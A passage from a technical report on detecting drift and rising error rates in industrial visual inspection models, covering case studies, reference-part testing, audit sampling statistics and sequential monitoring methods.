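| None | 84.2% | 0.45 | 0.57 | – |
| Brightness | 81.2% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 81.7% |
| Vibration | 76.6% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 79.7% |
| Noise | 74.1% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80.2% |
| Particles | 45.6% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 63.4% |

All four tests detected every change at the 5% level and gave no alarm on the unchanged images. However, the p-values did not reflect how much each change harmed the model. The brightness change lowered the model's performance by three points and particles lowered it by 39, yet MMD gave stronger evidence for the brightness change.

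The last column shows the model's scores after the researchers retrained it to produce similar internal features for old and new images, using labels only for the old ones. This avoids learning from wrong labels, and it helped in all four cases. DA-Faster, an established method with the same aim, helped with noise but made the model worse in the other three cases. The new method still left the model 21 points below its original score when there were particles in the images. Cleaning the lens or extracting the dust would presumably work better.

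### Solder inspection in time order

Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, used real records in the order they were produced. The records come from a machine that photographs solder joints on circuit boards and flags suspicious ones for a person to check. About 99% of the flags in the data are false. A model could reduce manual checking by releasing some flagged items automatically. It learns from measurements that the machine extracts from its images, not from the images themselves.

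The researchers wanted a model that released at least 40% of the false flags and missed no more than 1% of the real defects. They trained and tested several models on random samples from the first half of the records, and two types of decision-tree model met both targets on average. They then applied these models to the second half, divided into five consecutive periods:

| Period | Balanced random forest: miss rate / false flags released | Random forest: miss rate / false flags released |
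|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% / 67.5% | 10.2% / 66.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% / 48.7% | 14.6% / 52.4% |
| 3 | 8.6% / 65.3% | 15.0% / 65.4% |
| 4 | 9.4% / 78.0% | 10.9% / 76.0% |
| 5 | 9.3% / 41.5% | 11.0% / 39.7% |

Both models exceeded the 1% limit by a wide margin in the first period of production. Random sampling had hidden the problem because it drew the test records from the same weeks as the training records. If the plant had used that first period as the reference set for monitoring, the monitor would have compared later data with a period in which the models were already failing.

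The results visible to the plant would also have been a poor guide to the miss rate. Since nearly all flags are false, a plant can estimate the share of false flags released from the number of items that no longer need a check. For the balanced random forest, this share fell from 78.0% to 41.5% between the fourth and fifth periods, while the miss rate hardly changed. Engineers would probably have investigated the fall in period five but been satisfied with period four.

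Pfab and Rothering point out that, in this application, the model replaces the same manual checks that provide the labels needed to monitor it. The plant therefore knows less about the model's errors as the model replaces more of these checks.

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) provides evidence of drift over a longer period, though not from image inspection. It covers more than 40 months of data and reports both sudden shifts caused by suppliers and gradual drift, each of which significantly affected the model's performance. Possible causes include a supplier moving production to another site, buying different raw materials or changing its own quality checks, and the customer's engineers may not hear about any of these changes.

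### What commercial products monitor

Monitoring products mostly track quantities that need no labels. Robovision, which sells vision software to manufacturers, lists three for its monitoring tool: how often the model receives unfamiliar data, how many predictions it makes, and how those predictions are distributed across classes. The tool flags any figure that crosses a threshold the customer has set.

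The industrial studies suggest what such figures might miss. On Abbassi and colleagues' bottle line, a count of unfamiliar images based on low confidence would have stayed flat. A count based on embeddings might have risen, but it would have included many bottles that the model classified correctly. The number of predictions per class would not reveal a new defect that the model passes.

### Which failures and successes get published

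The published cases are not a fair sample of production lines, because researchers have little to write about when a model works well for a year. Abbassi and colleagues selected periods of failure, which makes drift look more damaging than it usually is. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 50 weeks of the year and 30% for the other two, its average error rate is 6%, but a study of the two bad weeks would report 30%.

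Other pressures make monitoring look better than it is. The people who report on a monitor have often designed it or work for the company that uses it, which gives them access that outsiders lack. Mascha, for example, built the Osram system and is unusually frank in listing its early failures. But companies have little reason to publish that they switched off a monitor after too many false alarms, and good reason not to disclose that they shipped defective parts.

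Confidentiality makes the reports hard to check. Abbassi and colleagues could not share their images because of agreements with their industrial partners. Pfab and Rothering examined 12 papers on machine learning for circuit-board assembly and found that none had published its data and code. Eleven of the papers did not examine how the data changed over time. Some set no target for success in advance, and one appears to have set its decision threshold on the same data it used to report results. Pfab and Rothering published their own data and code, and they suggest that anonymising sensitive data could allow other companies to do the same.

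These studies show that serious failures occur on real production lines, and that a model can fail while its confidence stays high. They do not provide enough evidence to estimate how often inspection models drift or how much accuracy a typical one loses in a year.

### What a convincing field trial would record

In a better trial, the researchers would choose the lines, fix the monitor's thresholds and define a harmful change before anything had gone wrong, then publish the results whether or not the monitor worked. They would need true labels for a random sample of parts throughout the trial, including parts that the model had passed. Without these labels, they could not identify the harmful changes that the monitor missed.

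The plant would also keep a dated log of everything that might affect the images or the correct labels, such as lamp replacements, lens cleaning, new material batches, tool repairs and revised quality standards. For each harmful change, the researchers could then report how many parts passed before the alarm and how many of those were defective. The time from the alarm to a working fix also matters, particularly if correcting the model takes months.

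Trials should report false alarms just as carefully, including how many occur per month, how long people spend on each, and whether operators still respond to alarms after six months. They should also compare the monitor with cheaper alternatives, as Mascha did with scheduled repairs. If a light meter and the daily reject rate reveal the same changes just as early, the plant doesn't need anything more complicated.

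Saving every image would let other researchers test new monitors on the same events, which would be especially valuable because harmful changes may be rare on any one line. If a monitor detects all five harmful changes in a trial, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55% (0.55⁵ is about 5%). To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of such changes, it would have to detect 29 out of 29. Few plants would have that many in a year, so the trial would probably need dozens of lines and several companies willing to share data on their failures.

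## Measuring errors with reference parts and labelled samples

The field trial proposed at the end of the last section needs true labels for a random sample of parts. A plant can collect similar evidence in everyday production by photographing a target that should always look the same, running parts whose condition it already knows, or asking people to re-inspect a sample of the parts the station has passed and rejected. These checks don't rely on the model's confidence or embeddings, but they take labour and production time, and they need very large numbers of parts when defects are rare.

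### Imaging checks on a fixed target

A standard from VDI, the German engineers' association, describes imaging checks for surface inspection in flat steel production (VDI, 2020). The inspection system photographs a reference pattern, which an operator can project onto the steel or mark with a laser. The software then compares sharpness and grey values with earlier readings. If the system still evaluates the pattern exactly as it did when it passed a full test with real samples, the operator can infer that the system still works as specified.

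This inference holds only if nobody has changed the hardware, software or settings since the full test. VDI also warns that the results are "neither complete nor sufficient", because the checks cover only the disturbances they were designed to detect.

A station that inspects separate parts could have a small plate beside the conveyor, visible in every image, with a grey patch, a sharp black edge and a cross. Suppose that at validation the patch had a brightness of 120 and the edge was three pixels wide. If the patch's brightness is now 108, the light has probably dropped by about 10%. If the edge is still three pixels wide, the focus is fine, and if the cross has moved six pixels to the left, something has moved the camera.

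Engineers can also use a plate to distinguish a lighting fault from a change in the product. A batch of dull steel makes the parts look darker but not the plate, whereas a failing lamp darkens both. However, a plate in one corner of the image may not reveal dust over the centre of the lens or a failed lamp on the far side.

VDI's standard also covers surfaces where two cameras' fields of view overlap. If the cameras' results for the overlap used to match and now differ, at least one camera has probably changed. But if the same fading lamp lights both views, the results might get worse together and still match.

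### Reference parts

A plant can run known good and defective parts through the whole station to test the model, which an imaging check doesn't do. Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, a guide to inspecting injectable medicines, recommend doing this before and after every batch. EU rules for sterile medicines, quoted in PDA Letter, require such tests before start-up and "at regular intervals throughout the batch".

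*Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* explains that tests with reference parts mainly confirm that the cameras, lights, triggers and product settings work. It says that if the system passes before and after a batch, it is reasonable to conclude that the system worked throughout. This reasoning works for a lasting fault, such as a broken cable, but the tests can miss a temporary one, such as sunlight that reaches the camera for an hour in the afternoon. Testing more often increases the risk that a defective test part ends up among the finished products. The page recommends extra tests after maintenance, a restart or suspected drift.

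The routine kit may contain only obvious defects, such as large particles and cracked or empty containers, and such a kit can miss a drop in performance. In the first section's example, the station rejected anything that scored above 25, and six of the ten defective parts scored 40. When all scores fell by 10, those six still scored 30, so a kit made up of them would have passed the test even though the miss rate had risen from 10% to 40%. The plant would have seen the drop in scores if it had recorded them as well as the decisions. The kit should also include some defects that the model only just detects.

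A kit also needs good parts, because a station that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a kit of only defective parts. Posset and colleagues allow plants to leave out the good parts when they test a machine against fixed detection targets, since machines don't get tired or biased. But then the plant has to measure false rejects some other way.

Artificial defects are risky to use with neural networks. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* gives the example of imitating a freeze-dried drug with plaster, which looks matt, whereas the real product has reflective crystals. A network trained on such imitations might learn to recognise plaster instead of the defect and still do well on a test kit made the same way.

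Reference parts also age. Posset and colleagues recommend cleaning kits after use, checking the defects at least every six months and keeping a logbook for each kit. Damage from handling can hide a loss of sensitivity, because a part with a second scratch is easier to reject. One precaution is to keep a second kit in storage and use it only occasionally.

Engineers can also store images of the reference parts and run the model on them again. This helps to locate a fault:

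| Model's scores on stored images | Fixed target | Scores of reference parts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Changed | Model or software |
| Same | Changed | Changed | Lighting, lens or camera |
| Same | Same | Changed | Worn parts, or a fault the target doesn't show |

The plant should not train the model on these parts, because the model may learn to recognise them individually. The plant also has to repeat the full test after retraining. VDI (2020), a separate standard on acceptance testing for image classifiers, states that its methods do not suit systems that change their own classification rules during use.

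None of these tests covers a type of defect that has never occurred. Posset and colleagues recommend adding new defects to the kit as the plant discovers them, but by then some defective parts may already have reached customers.

### How many defective parts a test needs

Suppose a station correctly rejects all 59 known defective parts in a test. If its true miss rate were 5%, the probability of this result would be 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%. The plant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 5%, but not that it is zero.

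The next table gives the number of defective parts needed for other limits, all at 95% confidence:

| Miss rate is at most | Parts needed if none is missed | Parts needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These figures are valid only if the test parts are a random sample of the defects that occur in production. A kit with 50 deep scratches and nine hairline cracks gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate for cracks, because even if the model detects all nine, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%.

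Repeated runs of the same parts cannot replace a larger sample of parts. Posset and colleagues recommend at least ten runs when a plant first qualifies a machine. Ten runs of six parts give 60 results, but if the station rejects the parts every time, this mainly shows that it reliably detects those six defects. Because the sample contains only six parts, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is still 39%. Repeated runs are still useful for finding borderline parts that the station rejects on some runs and passes on others.

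### Random audits of passed and rejected parts

A random sample of production can include defects that nobody thought to put in a kit, but it contains few defects. If one part in 1,000 is defective, inspectors have to check about 59,000 parts on average to find 59 defective ones. To be 95% sure of finding that many, they would have to check about 72,000.

Posset and colleagues recommend spending about ten seconds on manual inspection of each container, for at most four hours per person per day. At that rate, one person would need 41 working days to inspect 59,000 containers. The result would be an average over a long period, during which the station's performance might have changed.

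Small audits of passed parts are easy to misread. If inspectors check 1,000 passed parts and find no defects, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of passed parts are defective. But if only 0.1% of all parts are defective, even a station that passed every part would meet this limit, and an audit of 1,000 of its parts would have a 37% chance of finding no defects.

Audits of rejected parts are much more efficient. Checking 100 of them shows, to within about ten percentage points, what share are really defective. Combining both audits gives an estimate of the miss rate:

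miss rate = missed defects / (missed defects + caught defects).

The rejected parts supply the second number cheaply, but the first still depends on the few missed defects among thousands of good parts.

VDI (2024) covers a similar problem in flat steel, where a system records too many surface marks for people to establish the true class of every one. The standard gives separate methods for estimating, from samples, the share of reported defects that are real and the share of real defects that the system reports.

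Regular audits can still reveal a large failure. Posset and colleagues recommend manually re-inspecting a random sample of accepted containers from every batch of injectable medicines, and suggest tracking the results across batches. If a lamp fault suddenly leaves 1% of accepted parts defective, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one defective part.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

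Inspectors can find more missed defects by concentrating on parts that the model only just passed. Suppose a station passes 96,000 parts, ten of which are defective. Eight of the ten are among the 4,000 parts with scores closest to the threshold, and two are among the other 92,000. Inspectors have time to check 3,100 parts:

| Audit | Parts checked: near threshold / others | Defects found, on average | Average estimate of the ten missed defects | Standard error |
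|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 129 / 2,971 | 0.3 | 10 | 17 |
| Mixed | 800 / 2,300 | 1.7 | 10 | 10 |
| Near threshold only | 3,100 / 0 | 6.2 | 8 | 1.5 |

The mixed audit is about as precise as a random audit of 8,000 parts. Its standard error is still as large as the miss rate being estimated, so one audit of this size reveals little when that rate is already low.

To calculate the estimate, an engineer divides each defect found by the probability of selecting that part:

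estimated missed defects = sum of 1 / selection probability.

In the mixed audit, a part near the threshold has a selection probability of 800/4,000 = 1/5, so each defect found there counts as five. Any other part has a probability of 2,300/92,000 = 1/40, so each defect counts as 40. If the inspectors find two defects, both near the threshold, the estimated total is ten defects. Someone who didn't know how the parts were chosen might treat the audit as a simple random sample and calculate 2/3,100 × 96,000, or about 62.

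The station should therefore record each part's selection probability when it picks the part. An engineer may not be able to work out the probability later, because the threshold and the score distribution can change.

The audit near the threshold looks by far the most precise, but it can never find the other two defects. Suppose a new type of defect appears and the model passes 50 such parts with scores far from the threshold. The true number of missed defects rises to 60, but the near-threshold audit's average estimate stays at eight. The mixed audit has a 72% chance of finding at least one of the new defects, and its average estimate rises to 60.

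The same problem arises if people label only the parts referred to them because the model's confidence was low. On the bottle line that Abbassi and colleagues studied, only 7% of the model's errors during the failing period had low enough confidence for the filter to catch them, so an audit of the referred parts alone would have missed the other 93%. Every part therefore needs some chance of being selected for labelling, however confident the model is.

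### Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

A plant that receives a few labels every day will want to check the error rate daily. An ordinary confidence limit is valid for only one check, so repeated checks cause extra false alarms, as with the image tests in the sixth section. The monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas, introduced in the second section, avoids this problem.

One version uses imaginary bets, like the brightness monitor in the sixth section:

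1. Calculate an upper limit on the old error rate. If the model made 40 errors on 1,000 validation parts, the limit is about 5.2% at 95% confidence.
2. Add a tolerance, say two percentage points. The alarm level is then 7.2%.
3. Open an imaginary account for each possible current error rate, with one unit of money in each. After every labelled part, the account grows if the model was wrong and shrinks if it was right, at odds that would be fair if that error rate were the true one.
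4. When an account reaches 20 units, rule out its error rate. The lowest rate not yet ruled out is the lower limit on the current error rate.
5. Raise an alarm when this limit exceeds 7.2%.

If the true error rate is 15%, a well-chosen bet multiplies the account for the 7.2% limit by 2.08 after each error and by 0.916 after each correct decision, so the account reaches 20 after about 85 labelled parts. If the true rate is only 10%, reaching 20 takes about 570 parts, even with the best bet for that rate. The probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%, with 5% for each of the two limits.

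These numbers are manageable for monitoring overall errors or false rejects, but only defective parts count towards the miss rate. If one part in 1,000 is defective, collecting 85 defective parts at random would mean inspecting about 85,000 parts.

The betting version assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout monitoring. For rates that change, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different limit, which applies to the average error rate since monitoring began. A long period with few errors can therefore hide a recent rise in the error rate. Suppose the model has a 4% error rate over 10,000 labelled parts, then the rate jumps to 15%. The average doesn't pass 7.2% until about 4,100 more parts have been labelled.

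Starting new tests at intervals solves this problem but means that false alarms will eventually occur. If each test has a 2% chance of ever giving a false alarm and a new one starts every week, the average time to a false alarm is at least 50 weeks, which many plants could accept.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits with several kinds of artificial damage, using batches of 50 labelled images and a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only moving the digits sideways consistently caused a harmful rise in errors. To a person this was arguably the mildest change, so an engineer judging the damage by eye would probably have worried about the wrong images. In another test, on small photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised errors enough to trigger an alarm.

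### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to raise an alarm earlier with the same number of labels. They use a second model to label many images, then use the true labels to correct for its mistakes. This combines Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor with prediction-powered inference, the method used in the second section to correct a model's estimate for 1,000 bottles with a sample of 50.

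For a station that passes or rejects parts, the estimate is

error rate = errors in labelled sample + η × (disagreement on unlabelled parts − disagreement on labelled parts),

where each term is a share of parts, disagreement means that the two models give different answers, and η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose inspectors label 100 random parts and find that the station was wrong about 12. The second model disagrees with the station on ten of the 100 labelled parts and on 8% of 1,500 unlabelled ones. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12 + (8 − 10) = 10%. The labelled sample apparently contained slightly more difficult parts than usual.

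The second model helps if it disagrees with the station mainly where the station is wrong. Suppose it disagrees with ten of the station's decisions in the labelled sample, and nine of those are among the station's 12 errors. The standard error then falls from 3.2 to 2.1 percentage points, by Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula for prediction-powered averages. Without the second model, the plant would need about 240 labels for the same precision.

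If both models miss the same defects, comparing their predictions does not reveal those errors. The estimate is still correct on average, because the labelled sample includes such errors in their true proportion. This is a major advantage over the label-free monitors in the fifth section.

#### Experiments with few labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on small photographs with gradually increasing noise. At each step it received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. They also tested it on a language model that answered increasingly difficult questions. The table gives approximate times in steps:

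| Test | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with the second model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The delay fell by a fifth in the first test and by about an eighth in the second. A method without labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. In a further test, the monitored model supplied the extra labels itself, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

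The alarm came earlier with a better second model. On the questions, with η = 1, it came at step 528 with the weakest of five models and at step 461 with the strongest. Choosing η from earlier data brought these forward to steps 509 and 450.

These gains are useful but not dramatic, and the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A plant would probably want a stricter limit, which would lengthen the delays with or without the second model.

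The method can also be slower than using labels alone. At η = 1, a single estimate can fall anywhere from −100% to 200%, so the monitor needs a wider safety margin. Zhang and colleagues give approximate formulas for the delay and an example with a true error rate of 50% and an alarm level of 42%. If each method uses its best setting in those formulas, the second model has to reduce the variance of the estimates by about 38% for the method to be as fast as using labels alone.

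#### What the guarantee requires

The limit on false alarms holds for any second model and any type of shift, but it requires true labels for a random sample at every step, and the labelled and unlabelled parts must come from the same production. A plant that labels only doubtful parts, or compares Monday's labels with Friday's images, breaks these conditions. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for changing error rates, the monitor tracks the average since the start, so an earlier good period can delay the alarm.

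Rare defects remain a problem. If one part in 1,000 is defective and the plant labels one part per step, it would expect to label 0.76 defective parts in 760 steps. The second model may flag some parts that the station passed, and these would be worth checking. But with so few labelled defects, the plant can't tell how many defects both models are missing.

### Inspectors' errors and late labels

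Audit results also depend on how well the inspectors detect defects. Posset and colleagues treat visual inspection for particles as probabilistic, and their guide defines "reliable" detection of a visible particle as a probability of at least 70%. If inspectors find 70% of the defects in an audit, they will find, on average, seven of every ten that the station missed. The plant can correct the count by dividing by 0.7, provided that it knows this rate and that the defects in the audit are no harder to see than those used to measure it. They may well be harder, since a faint scratch that the station missed is likely to be hard for people to see too.

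False alarms by inspectors can do more damage to the estimate. Posset and colleagues suggest that a person should reject no more than 5% to 10% of good containers in a qualification test. At 5%, an inspector who checks 1,000 passed parts, one of them defective, would wrongly flag about 50 good ones. If two parts were defective instead of one, the number flagged would hardly change. A second inspector or a laboratory measurement should therefore check every defect reported in an audit.

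A plant can measure its inspectors' error rates by giving them parts whose condition is already known, mixed with others. Quality Training Portal, a training site, recommends using at least 20 parts and at least two inspectors, who check each part at least twice without knowing which are bad. Twenty parts is a small test, so if ten are defective and an inspector finds all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

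Even a larger test may make inspectors look better than they are. Posset and colleagues doubt that a test can reproduce fatigue at the end of a shift, because nervousness keeps people alert. They recommend a break of at least five minutes after every half hour of inspection. Hiding known defective parts among ordinary audit samples would give a more realistic measure of inspectors' performance, as long as someone removes all the parts afterwards.

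Late labels delay any alarm that depends on them. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts labels in delayed batches, but the line keeps running in the meantime. Suppose a laboratory takes three days to return results, and the line makes 1,250 parts an hour around the clock. The line will make 90,000 parts before the first relevant label arrives. If one part in 1,000 is defective, that includes about 90 defective parts. If a fault has raised the miss rate from 10% to 40%, the model will have passed about 36 of them instead of nine.
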